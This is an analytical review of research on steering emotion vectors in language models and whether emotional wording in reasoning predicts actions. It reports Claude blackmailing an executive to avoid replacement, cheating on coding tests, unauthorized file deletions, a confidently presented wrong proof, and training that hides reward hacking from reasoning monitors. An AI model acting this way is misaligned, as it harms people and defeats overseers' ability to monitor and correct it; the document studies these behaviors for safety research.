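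The paper's appendix prints full steered transcripts only for a separate test, in which Claude can blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped. There, the same "desperate" vector at the same strength produced frantic reasoning and a threat partly in capitals, so adding it doesn't always leave the tone calm. The coding task may show a floor effect, because writing a function to add numbers gives Claude less occasion for emotional language than a story in which it will be wiped within minutes.

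For reward hacking, the appendix has only a probe reading, though it suggests one way a level tone could arise. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a speaker has one emotion but displays another, and used them to build what they call emotion deflection vectors. In one dialogue, an employee who is desperate after missing a promotion chats calmly about the colleague who got it. In a reward-hacking transcript, the "anger deflection" probe rose more than the ordinary "angry" probe when Claude began to suspect an error in the test.

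Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the deflection vectors represent leaving an emotion unexpressed when the situation calls for it, rather than hidden anger. When they steered a fictional character toward fear deflection, the character denied the fear, saying "I'm not afraid of anything". Steering with deflection vectors also had little or no effect on blackmail, although hidden anger might be expected to increase it.

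If that is right, Claude has a partly separate representation of which emotions to show. Researchers could test this on the coding tasks by subtracting "calm" while adding a deflection vector. If the capitals and exclamations disappeared but the cheating continued, the deflection vector would have changed tone without changing behavior. Together with the "desperate" result, that would be a double dissociation.

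### What the missing controls leave open

Without random vectors for comparison, it is hard to say how often steering with an arbitrary vector of the same size would change the rate of cheating. General damage to the model is still unlikely to explain the overall pattern, because damage should be about as harmful whether researchers add or subtract a vector, and here reversing the sign reversed the effect. At a strength of 0.05, Claude also stayed coherent enough to spot a mathematical pattern and write a function that used it.

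A more serious concern is that steering with other meaningful directions might also increase cheating. Claude only discovers the shortcut if it keeps looking after sum() fails, and the unsteered run in the excerpts ended when Claude stopped looking. A vector that made Claude more persistent could therefore raise the cheating rate just by leading it to make more attempts. This would be easy to test, since "stubborn" is one of the 171 emotion words for which Sofroniew and colleagues made vectors. They report cheating rates only for "desperate" and "calm", so it is also unclear whether fear or anger would have the same effect. Knowing how many attempts Claude made in each run would help, because persistence couldn't explain a higher rate of cheating per attempt.

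The drop in cheating from 30% to 0% is some evidence that Claude uses this direction even without steering. But a fixed strength of −0.05 may have subtracted more of the "desperate" direction than Claude's activations contained, so the drop might come from the opposite of desperation. Subtracting exactly the amount present would be a better test.

### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't steer Claude Sonnet 4.5 because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. They have tried the method on open models, but most of these attempts don't measure cheating. *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* applies the method to Llama 3.1 8B but covers only the first part of the original study, which finds the vectors and relates them to stated preferences.

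Finding emotion vectors in another model is also limited evidence, because a probe could succeed by picking up vocabulary associated with each emotion. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the decoding step with static word vectors, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify the emotion a story conveyed, even when the topic was new and the story never named the emotion. A story that never uses the word "nervous" can still mention sweaty palms and a pounding heart. This criticism does not apply to steering, because averaged word vectors have no behavior to change.

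Two of the replications examine how steering changes the text. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier detected the intended change in 37 of 40 comparisons. In GPT-2, raising the strength of steering toward calm from 0.01 to 0.02 cut the classifier's probability of anger for an aggressive passage from 0.945 to 0.041. Jeong describes such results as behavioral change, but they concern only the tone of the text, which this report counts as expression. The models made no choices that could be scored separately.

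Jeong also found that several models became incoherent at strengths that left Claude coherent. For the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 15 at a strength of 0.005 to 1,870 at 0.05. Jeong added the vector at every layer, so the same strength may be a much larger intervention than it was in Claude.

*Does GPT-2 have a fear direction* shows how easily a breakdown can look like an emotion. GPT-2 repeated "I was so confused" at one steering strength and "I was so angry" at a higher one. Its author hoped to reproduce the Claude result, but concluded that GPT-2 loops whenever something pushes it into an unfamiliar state, and that it had probably just picked up a common emotional phrase. Steering with a random vector of the same size would test this directly.

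*Gemotions* measured behavior with the blackmail test on Gemma 4 31B, running 100 trials per condition. The model blackmailed in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. These changes are in the same direction as in Claude, but they are weaker evidence of causal influence than *Gemotions* claims. The largest gap, nine points, is slightly less than two standard errors, and the gap between "desperate" and no steering could easily be chance. The high starting rate also left little room for an increase. A test with a lower starting rate would be more informative, as would a test of cheating on code, which *Gemotions* doesn't include.

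*When Coding Agents Get Frustrated* comes closest to testing for a dissociation between expressed emotion and behavior, since it counts emotional markers in the text separately from whether the code works. In its final experiment, three open coding models each had four programming tasks, with up to three attempts per task. Steering toward "desperate" lowered the pass rate from 100% to 75% for Qwen3-Coder, left it at 75% for Devstral, and lowered it from 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 Lite. With four tasks per condition, each drop is a single task. Steering away from "desperate" lowered Qwen3-Coder's pass rate by the same amount, so its drop is hard to attribute to desperation.

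Across models, marker scores were a poor indicator of performance. Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek had the same average score, even though Qwen3-Coder passed 85% of tasks over all conditions and DeepSeek passed 15%. But the score counts phrases about shortcuts and visible tests along with profanity and capitals, so it mixes tone with hints of cheating. The tasks also all had honest solutions. The study proposed tasks that would tempt a model to hardcode its answers, but did not run any.

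*Emotion steering moves cheat*, which used Gemma 2 2B, is the only replication that measured cheating on impossible coding tasks. In its scenarios, the model has failed seven attempts and faces shutdown if it fails the eighth. The model can cheat in one scenario by changing a setting that marks the solution as verified, and in another by copying a stored answer. The steering used "calm" alone or "calm" combined with "confident", at a strength of 0.15. Each condition had about 50 runs.

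| Cheating rate | No steering | "Calm" subtracted | "Calm" added | Both subtracted | Both added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the setting | 26% | 28% | 22% | 4% | 44% |
| Copying the answer | 46% | 24% | 13% | 0% | 8% |

In the first scenario, adding "calm" and "confident" together increased cheating. The "confident" vector may be responsible, since adding "calm" alone made almost no difference. In Claude, by contrast, adding "calm" reduced cheating. In the second scenario, every kind of steering, positive or negative, reduced cheating. We would expect this if steering simply disrupted the model, but Claude's results do not show this pattern.

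These figures also need caution because a language model labeled which responses counted as cheating, and a second model's labels often differed. Agreement between the two, corrected for chance, was 0.44, where 1 is perfect. The forum LessWrong automatically rejected the write-up under its rule against text written with language models. The study did not score emotional wording, and none of the other replications measured it alongside cheating.

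## Emotional language in a model's reasoning and the action that follows

Sofroniew and colleagues also steered Claude in a story where it faces replacement. Models have little reason to write emotionally when adding up a list of numbers, but in this story Claude writes out its reasoning before it acts, often emotionally, so researchers can compare the tone with the action that follows. Tone was a poor guide to action in this test. Claude blackmailed more often both when steering made its reasoning frantic and when steering made it cool and confident. With strong steering toward anger, the reasoning became furious and the blackmail rate came back down.

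### The blackmail test

In the story, Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant that can read a company's email. Alex learns from the emails that a new AI system will soon replace it, that the chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, is in charge of the transition, and that Kyle is having an affair. Claude reasons in a scratchpad and then decides whether to send any emails. When it doesn't blackmail Kyle, it typically considers that he may want to wipe it, decides that it lacks evidence, and sends nothing.

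| Steering | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Toward "desperate" (+0.05) | 72% |
| Away from "calm" (−0.05) | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" (−0.05) | 0% |
| Toward "calm" (+0.05) | 0% |

These percentages fit 50 runs per condition, the number Sofroniew and colleagues ran for each prompt in a related analysis. With that many runs, the rise from 22% to 72% would be nearly six standard errors. If the true rate were 22%, Claude would go 50 runs without blackmail only about four times in a million. The difference between 72% and 66% could easily be chance.

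The team used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 because the final one recognizes the scenario as a test so readily that it never blackmails anyone in it. The results are therefore good evidence about what the vectors can do, but they provide little evidence about how often the released model would blackmail anyone.

The related analysis used six versions of the story without steering. Versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, even on the last tokens before Claude began to reason. Claude had written nothing yet, so its own emotional wording can't have caused these readings. However, a story that describes a more desperate situation could raise both the "desperate" reading and the rate of blackmail, and six versions are too few to rule this out.

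### Four mismatches between tone and action

Sofroniew and colleagues steered with several other emotion vectors and read the resulting transcripts.

| Steering | Tone of the reasoning | Effect on blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Toward "desperate" | Frantic | More |
| Away from "calm" | Panicked, with capitals | More, but at −0.1 Claude often told the whole company instead |
| Away from "nervous" | Cool, with few moral reservations | More |
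| Toward "angry" | Enraged at high strength | Most at about +0.025, then less |
| Toward "happy" or "sad" | Not described | Less |

In one unsteered run, Claude noted that Kyle's restrictions on it would start in seven minutes and decided that it had to act. The "desperate" probe read high as Claude made this decision. Claude then drafted a polite email, and a reader who saw only that email might miss the threat. The email mentioned "sensitive personal information about your situation with Jessica" and proposed discussing other approaches to security.

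Steering away from "calm" made the reasoning much more extreme. In one of these runs, Claude wrote "Be professional. Be normal." in a passage about blackmailing someone to avoid being murdered. It was planning to write its email in a different tone from its reasoning. This is weak evidence for a hidden state, since a model imitating fictional blackmailers would also write a panicked inner monologue followed by a composed letter. Steering also doesn't always produce a composed message. In the "desperate" run, the threat was partly in capitals.

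Without steering, Claude usually expresses some ethical concern even when it goes on to blackmail Kyle. Subtracting "nervous" removed much of this concern and made blackmail more likely. Claude argued that blackmail was "ethically justified" and described using leverage for good outcomes as "strategic excellence". A monitor looking for distress would not have flagged this reasoning.

This result fits the internal-state account. A person who became less nervous would probably sound calmer and act more boldly, and the model's expression and behavior both changed in that direction. But it contradicts the assumption that more emotion means worse behavior, which is a problem for anyone who treats emotional reasoning as a warning sign.

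Steering Claude toward "angry" raised its blackmail rate at first, but stronger steering lowered it. At a strength of +0.1, Claude emailed the entire company about the affair, ending with "Let him BURN." Sofroniew and colleagues think that extreme anger disrupted its planning, since revealing a secret to everyone destroys its value as a threat. But the rate fell partly because they did not count exposing the affair as blackmail, though it is about as bad for Kyle. If they had counted every run in which Claude used the affair against him, the rate might have kept rising with steering strength.

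If rage keeps increasing while blackmail rises and then falls, the association between them would also appear to reverse, even though the researchers varied only one vector.

Steering toward either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, which is evidence against the idea that unpleasant emotion in general causes it. But the reductions could also have occurred because steering disrupted Claude's reasoning. To blackmail Kyle, Claude has to connect the affair with its own replacement and then form a plan. Testing random vectors of similar strength would help rule this explanation out.

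All these descriptions of tone come from reading transcripts, not from scoring every run. The most direct test would use only the unsteered runs. A judge who couldn't see the action would score the emotion in each scratchpad, and the researchers would check whether the 22% of runs that ended in blackmail scored higher than the rest. Comparing steered conditions can't replace this test, because each vector may affect the tone and the action separately.

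Changing a model's training provides separate evidence. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained only by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example responses, often written by another "teacher" model. This Gemini expressed negative emotion and blackmailed in a similar test. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the blackmail, but leaving those prompts out did not. The choice of teacher had less effect on negative emotion. This looks like a single dissociation, but Engels and Nanda warn that the prompts in their experiment may have contained too little to determine how the model behaves in emotional situations.

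### Distress that follows an error

Emotional language in a model's reasoning can accompany a bad outcome without causing it. The clearest example is in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. During training, the model sometimes switched back and forth between two answers while its reasoning became distressed, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing".

In one case, Claude had to find the area S of a triangle and reached the equation

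−½S = −12.

Claude worked out that multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but kept writing 48. It wrote "AAGGH", suggested that a demon had possessed it, and blamed its fingers. At the end it derived 24 again, then gave 48 as its final answer.

The error came from training data that wrongly listed 48 as the correct answer, so training had rewarded Claude for giving it. When Anthropic traced the written "48" back through the network, it found that an internal feature promoting "48" was already active while Claude was processing the problem, so the source of the error was in place before Claude wrote anything distressed. Across many such transcripts, distressed reasoning would predict wrong answers and might be a useful warning sign, but reducing the distress would not correct the wrong label in the training data.

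Claude has no fingers, so that part of the outburst clearly comes from human writing, but something else may also have been behind it. Anthropic examined the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature for panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also in many long chains of thought with no expressed distress. Anthropic estimates that the feature was genuinely active in about 0.5% of episodes of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for good answers.

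The panic feature is active while the text stays calm, so the internal readout doesn't match the expressed emotion. This is weak evidence of hidden panic, because the feature might respond to long, difficult reasoning in general, which people often describe in anxious terms. Anthropic does not describe steering with this feature, so its effect on Claude's answers is unknown.

A smaller mismatch involved frustration. Claude was trying to evaluate an integral, and its algebra kept leading back to I = I. A frustration feature was active, but Claude wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then "This is amazing." Read on their own, these words sound at least as much like delight as frustration.

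The system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports emotion readings averaged over 40 episodes of answer thrashing. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when Claude first wrote the wrong answer, stayed high while it struggled, and returned to normal when it recovered. "Safe", "content" and "calm" did the opposite. This timing fits the error causing an emotion-like state better than the state causing the error. The state could still affect what Claude does next. Claude usually recovered, but it occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer. Steering could test whether a calmer Claude gives up less often.

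Anthropic estimates that these episodes occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. It also found causes besides wrong labels, since Claude could get stuck on other memorized sequences, such as variable names in code.

In longer failures, the text only sometimes matched the readings. In one run, a tool returned no output and Claude tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "desperate" reading rose gradually, and Claude wrote code comments such as "# This is getting desperate". In another run, Claude tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" reading rose while Claude repeatedly wrote that it was stuck, then dropped when Claude settled for a trivial case by setting variables to zero. By the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" readings had risen, and Claude confidently presented a wrong proof. A monitor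 that checked only for distress near the end would have missed the most misleading part of the response.

### Calm before destructive actions

In the coding and blackmail experiments, steering Claude toward calm reduced misbehavior. Anthropic found nearly the reverse when it studied destructive actions by an earlier version of Mythos Preview. These were hard-to-undo actions that the user had not authorized, such as deleting files or overwriting another developer's work.

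The researchers took real transcripts of Claude working on code, cut them off just before a destructive action, and had the model continue under different kinds of steering.

| Steering toward | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
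| Careful character traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The pattern also appeared without steering. Just before Claude took a destructive action, positive emotion readings were higher and negative ones lower than before it stopped to think in similar transcripts. The effect is therefore less likely to be an artefact of steering the activations too strongly.

Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act immediately, while negative ones make it stop and ruminate, so that it notices the risks. If this is right, much of the effect comes through the written reasoning, and depends on whether Claude deliberates at all rather than on how emotional it sounds. Researchers could test this by making Claude deliberate for the same length of time in every condition. If "peaceful" steering still increased destructive actions, it would have to be affecting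 behavior in some other way too.

Nervousness may have had a similar restraining effect in the blackmail test. Desperation seems to work differently, perhaps because it gives Claude a reason to act before it is too late. A single rule for monitoring emotional reasoning would fail. Treating distress as a danger sign might catch some of the blackmail but would miss many of the deletions, which followed calm reasoning.

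### Whether the written reasoning affects the choice

Emotional wording in a chain of thought can influence an action only if the chain of thought does. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a model may have largely made its choice before it starts to reason. They trained a simple probe to predict whether a model would call an external tool, such as a search engine. The probe predicted this with high confidence from activations recorded before the model began its response, in some cases before it produced any reasoning tokens. Steering along the direction for this decision reversed the model's behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the decision changed, the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

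If emotional actions work the same way, the model might decide what to do first and then write frantic reasoning about that decision in its scratchpad. The blackmail readings taken before Claude began reasoning would fit this, but they don't establish it.

An experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) suggests that the reasoning text has a larger effect on the action. It paired the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, where the model had chosen a different action. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that had originally followed the transplanted reasoning, depending on how much of the reasoning was included, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that had originally followed the prompt. The effect was strong even with only the first 10% of the original reasoning.

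These results are compatible, because a model can start with a leaning that a probe detects and then change its choice when it reads different reasoning. But transplanted reasoning carries facts and arguments as well as tone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of emotional wording. To test that effect, researchers could transplant calm and frantic versions of the same reasoning, with the same facts and options in the same order. If the actions were the same, the emotional wording would have no effect of its own on the choice.

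The timing of a decision also seems to depend on the task. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, Chaipat, Das and Dube (2026) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B play 250 games of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. After each sentence of reasoning, they asked the model what kind of opponent it faced and what it would do. Its choice of action settled at a median of 98% of the way through the reasoning, while its view of the opponent settled earlier, at medians of 29% to 88% depending on the opponent.

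The study tracked expressions of confusion but didn't score emotion. These expressions became rarer as the games went on, and the model grew more confident whether or not it was right, so more confident wording didn't indicate better play. The most instructive mistakes came against an opponent that copied the model's last move. In 94.6% of the cases where the model misidentified this opponent, it had identified it correctly earlier in the same reasoning and then changed its answer.

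Chaipat and colleagues also looked for ideas that the model used but didn't write down, using a method that estimates which words an activation is likely to lead the model to write later. They found concepts related to a fear of exploitation or punishment in the early and middle layers, even where the reasoning left them out. "Fear" may be too strong a word, since any competent player has to consider whether an opponent will exploit it. Still, the result shows that activations can contain a consideration that the chain of thought omits.

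### Emotional words and choices in games

Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, come closest to connecting emotional words in reasoning with later choices. They used vectors built from people's descriptions of emotional events to steer small models toward six emotions in seven types of game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, bargaining games and auctions. They replaced emotional wording in the answer options with neutral wording, and had the models play both with and without a chain of thought.

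Steering the models toward an emotion changed their choices, but the changes were often unstable and not always in the direction that the same emotion would push a person. In Qwen3, choices were more sensitive to steering when the reasoning was longer and contained more emotional words.

One would expect this whether emotional wording carried part of the effect into the choice or a stronger induced state separately produced more emotional words and a larger change in behavior. Reasoning length also complicates the interpretation, because Lin and colleagues added the vector at every token, so a model that reasoned for longer received more steering. They could separate these explanations by stopping the steering when the reasoning ends, or by replacing the emotional words with neutral ones before the model chooses.

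It is also uncertain how well the vectors induced the intended emotions. To check, the team steered Qwen2.5 models one layer at a time and asked them to pick their current emotion from a list. Steering toward anger made "anger" the most likely choice in up to 29 of 88 layers, while steering toward fear made "fear" the most likely choice in at most seven. Models can be trained to deny emotions, so the low figure for fear doesn't prove that the steering failed, but it makes results about fear harder to interpret. Overlap between emotions is a further problem in small models. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), which tests agents on a gambling task, found that anger and sadness clearly overlapped in Gemma 3 4B and Phi-4 Mini, so an apparent effect of anger in those models could partly be an effect of sadness.

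### When training changes what the reasoning mentions

Training that penalizes a model's written reasoning can make it mention shortcuts less often without reducing how often it takes them. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over a small training run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the training process, so the penalty is the likely cause.

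Google measured shortcuts rather than emotions, but penalizing panicked reasoning could similarly teach a model only to omit panic from its chain of thought. Any link between the wording and the action would then weaken, and calm reasoning would no longer be good evidence of a calm state. Soligo and colleagues had the same worry about training Gemma to stop expressing distress.

Training can also change the internal readings. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. Readings for "brooding", "gloomy" and "vulnerable" rose, while those for "playful", "exuberant" and "spiteful" fell. The changes were similar for neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (r = 0.90), so training seems to have shifted the readings in general, not only in distressing situations. A model's restrained tone may therefore reflect a change in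 its activations, a learned habit of leaving emotion out, or both.

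## Inducing emotion-like states without emotional words

When a model writes freely before it acts, its own wording might be what changes the action. Researchers can rule this out with an experiment that has no emotional vocabulary in the input and no room for any in the output. If an induced state still changes the model's choice, visible emotional wording can't explain the change. In the closest experiment so far, Claude answers with a single letter.

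### Anxiety from anxious text

Early experiments put the emotion into the prompt. In *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias*, Coda-Forno, Witte and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short passages about something that made them anxious, then placed these passages before questions to six models. For comparison, they used neutral passages about a fact the models knew.

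All six models scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after the anxious passages than after the neutral ones. This is weak evidence of an internal state, because a model that has just read an anxious passage is likely to continue in an anxious tone whether or not it has such a state.

The behavioral test used ambiguous questions. One describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The unbiased answer is that there isn't enough information. Compared with no passage, anxious passages raised the odds of a biased answer by a factor of about 1.9 (0.62 in log-odds), and neutral passages raised them by a factor of about 2.0 (0.71).

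Most of the increase therefore came from putting any passage at all before the question. Passages that produced higher anxiety scores also produced slightly more bias, with the odds rising about 8% per unit of the score. GPT-4 and Claude 1 did not show this pattern, possibly because they had seen the bias questions in training. Without the neutral passages, Coda-Forno and colleagues could easily have attributed nearly the whole effect to anxiety.

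### Situations that raise emotion readings

A prompt can also describe a frightening situation without using words that express fear. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude the message "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain" with different values of X. They read the emotion probes at the colon just before Claude's reply, and the readings changed with the dose. Since only the number varied, the change must come from what the number means in that sentence.

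In the cheerful request for more Tylenol, early layers showed no systematic difference between the safe and dangerous doses. The "terrified" reading rose in later layers and peaked just before the reply. In another test, a user says their marriage has been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. On those shared words, the two versions barely differed in early layers but did differ in late ones, and the "happy" reading before the reply was much higher in the good version. This test is less well controlled than the dose test because "hard" and "good" are themselves evaluative.

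The stories behind these probes were not supposed to name the emotion, but the token that the "desperate" vector promotes most strongly is "desperate". The vector seems to connect the behavior in the stories with a word they left out, so it represents more than their vocabulary. Adding the vector therefore pushes Claude toward emotional words, so a test of behavior has to restrict what Claude can write.

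Readings also change while Claude works. On the list-summation task without steering, the "desperate" reading was low while Claude read the instructions. It rose after the first failed test, rose further as the failures continued and Claude considered using the shortcut formula, and fell when the tests passed. In a separate coding session, the "desperate" reading rose and the "happy" reading fell when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do.

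In these cases, the probe may partly be responding to Claude's own text. Claude called the time limit "unreasonably strict", a phrase a frustrated programmer would write even though it contains no emotional words. For their shorter case studies, the researchers also looked through the transcripts with the highest readings, so these examples can't show how often failure raises the "desperate" reading.

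None of these readings shows an effect on behavior. Across eight other prompts, the readings at the colon closely predicted the readings over the first 20 tokens of the reply (r = 0.87), but both are internal measures.

### Choices made with one letter

In the preference experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, the prompt asks "Would you prefer to (A) … or (B) …?" and the researchers begin Claude's reply with an opening parenthesis. They count whichever of "A" and "B" the model scores higher as the next token as its choice, so Claude doesn't write any reasoning first. The experiment uses all 64 × 63 = 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. Each pair appears in both orders, so a habit of choosing "A" can't favor any activity.

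On the standard Elo scale, if activity *i* has a rating *D* points above activity *j*, the expected chance that it wins is

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

Two activities with equal ratings each have an even chance of winning a match. A lead of 212 points, the average gain from steering toward "blissful", raises that chance to 77%, and a deficit of 303, the average loss from "hostile", lowers it to 15%. These figures assume that the opponent's rating stays the same. In standard Elo, one side gains the points the other loses, so if the team used it, the unsteered half of the activities would have fallen by 212 as the steered half rose. The gap would then be 424 points, and the steered activity would win 92% of matches that had been even.

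The shift is modest compared with the full range of ratings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, "format data into tables and spreadsheets" 1,374, and "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" 583. Even with an average "blissful" boost, the fraud activity would score well below the spreadsheet activity.

This design rules out expressed emotion as a cause better than the coding and blackmail tests do. Some activities contain emotional language, such as being "genuinely thanked", but the text is the same with and without steering, so that language can't explain the change. Claude also has no chance to write a panicked or delighted sentence and then act on it.

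General disruption is also a poor explanation, because damage alone would not have made the size of steering's effect follow each probe's original correlation with the ratings so closely across the 35 vectors. Most of the pattern may come from valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. When a language model rated the valence of each emotion word, its ratings correlated at 0.76 with how strongly the emotion's probe predicted preference. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a general sense of good and bad than for separate effects of bliss, pride or gratitude.

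A bigger concern is that the steering strength was 0.5, ten times the strength that made Claude cheat reliably on the list-summation task. To see how this affected Claude's understanding, the team asked it to describe the activities under steering. With "blissful" at 0.3, Claude called defrauding elderly people "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5 it no longer mentioned fraud and wrote about making someone's day brighter. With "hostile" at 0.5 it insulted the user. Claude may have been choosing a different, nicer activity that the vector had substituted for the original. If the vectors had only made the descriptions less clear to Claude, good activities would have lost points and bad ones gained them, with little change in the average.

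The steering also applied only to the words describing an activity, not to Claude's reply, so it was more like making an option look appealing than putting the model in a good mood. Goldenberg and Gross argue that Claude's emotion representations change its output but don't reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotion does in animals. Measuring a one-letter choice can't resolve this objection, because the model performs the same amount of computation however it "feels" about the options.

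### A direction learned from choices

Sofroniew's vectors came from emotional stories, so the experiment arguably brings emotional language back in through the activations. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) avoided this by learning a direction from the model's choices. They offered Google's Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time, such as a math problem and a piece of writing, and recorded which one it completed. From these choices they estimated how much the model valued each task, then trained a probe to predict those values from its activations.

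They then added the probe's direction to the words of the first task and subtracted it from the words of the second. As the strength went from −0.06 to +0.06, the chance of Gemma choosing the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%. A random direction of the same size had no effect. The steering worked about as well when one task was harmful and the other benign. Gemma goes on to do the task it chooses, so this is a clearer behavioral effect than Claude's stated preferences. The team chose the range of strengths after looking at the results, partly to keep the output coherent, but an effect this large probably doesn't depend on that choice.

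It is less clear that the direction has anything to do with emotion. The same probe separates true statements from false ones, so the direction may represent something closer to approval. But it tracks more than the content of a task. The probe scored benign responses above harmful ones under Gemma's default persona, and a prompt giving the model an evil persona reversed the order. The order did not reverse for a probe trained on a separate text-encoding model, which represents the content of the conversation.

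The method also failed in a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B. The probe predicted the value of new tasks better than in Gemma (r = 0.94 against 0.87), but steering along it did not shift choices by a comparable amount. An accurate probe therefore does not guarantee that the model uses the probe's direction to choose.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) derives emotion vectors from images and adds them to the activations of models that take both images and text as input. Adding a vector raised the probability of the matching emotion and, on average, lowered the probabilities of the other five. Random directions of the same length served as a control. Because the experiment measures the model's prediction of an emotion, it is evidence about where the vectors can come from, not about how they affect behavior.

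### Steering valence, arousal and dominance

*How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an induced emotional state changes how well a model solves problems. Its method, E-STEER, describes an emotion by its valence (how pleasant it is), arousal (how intense it is) and dominance (how much in control someone feels), each on a scale from −10 to 10. The prompt contains only the task, and E-STEER induces the emotion by changing the activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

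The method uses a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Anthropic used to find the panic feature in Claude. It works as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on the activations at layer 17. Its encoder turns the activations *h* into features *z*, and its decoder turns *z* back into activations.
2. Give the model pairs of prompts that contain the same task but different emotion labels, and compare the features.
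3. For each of the three dimensions, take the 50 features that differ most, and keep those that respond consistently across pairs.
4. Increase these features together, decode the result, and subtract what the decoder gives without the increase. The difference is a direction *u* in activation space.
5. Scale the direction to the length of *h* and add it while the model works on a task.

If each *u* has length one, the result is

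h′ = h + α‖h‖(s_v u_v + s_a u_a + s_d u_d),

where ‖h‖ is the length of *h*, α sets the overall strength, and each *s* is the chosen setting divided by its maximum, so it runs from −1 to 1. The decoder is linear, so the original features cancel in step 4 and the direction is the same for every task. In practice, E-STEER adds fixed vectors much as other steering methods do, and the autoencoder's role is to find them. The formula in the paper counts the sign of the setting twice, which would make −3 and +3 push the same way. The results differ between positive and negative settings, so the software presumably counts it once.

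Sun and colleagues report the best settings relative to neutral:

| Measure | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at logic, code and math | 3.4% higher (positive settings) | 4.7% higher (at +3) | Up to 14.5% higher (best setting varies) |
| Safety risk | 52.7% lower (at −3) | 21.7% lower (at −3) | 68.3% improvement (at +6) |
| Success of a multi-step agent | 16.0% higher (at −3) | 16.7% higher (at +3) | 28.0% higher (at +3) |

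These are relative changes, and the absolute ones can be small. In a repeat of the logic test with random sampling, accuracy rose from 57.5% at neutral valence to 60.7% at +3 and +6, a gain of 3.2 percentage points, or 5.6% relative to neutral. For a gap of this size to reach two standard errors, two separate samples would need about 1,900 questions each, or fewer if both conditions used the same questions. Comparing the best of several settings with neutral also exaggerates the benefit, because chance alone will make some setting look better.

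The harmful effects of strong steering were larger, and performance usually followed an inverted U, with the best results at moderate settings. Sun and colleagues relate this to the finding that people perform best at moderate arousal. But steering that only disrupted the model would also produce an inverted U, since stronger steering would disrupt it more. The positions of the peaks are more informative, because they were often at +3 or −3 instead of zero and depended on the task.

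The change in success may partly reflect how often the model finished its answer. The model produced a readable answer within the length limit 33.1% more often with positive valence than with negative valence. If the scoring counts unfinished answers as failures, negative valence could lower accuracy without making the reasoning worse.

In the safety tests, Qwen at high dominance often replied only that it could not answer, which is safe but not useful. In a check on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, highly excited or confident settings could instead get past the model's safeguards. Sun and colleagues consider the overall trends consistent across the two models, but a more "confident" state seems to have made Qwen more cautious and gpt-oss-20B less so.

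The agent splits its work between a planner, a decider that judges both plans and answers, and an executor that uses tools. Steering affected the executor least. A valence of −3 increased the share of initial plans that were workable by 33.2%, and an arousal of +3 made the agent revise its plan 46.0% less often. The best setting for one part was not always the best for the whole agent. Workable plans were most common at an arousal of −3, but the agent completed the most tasks at +3.

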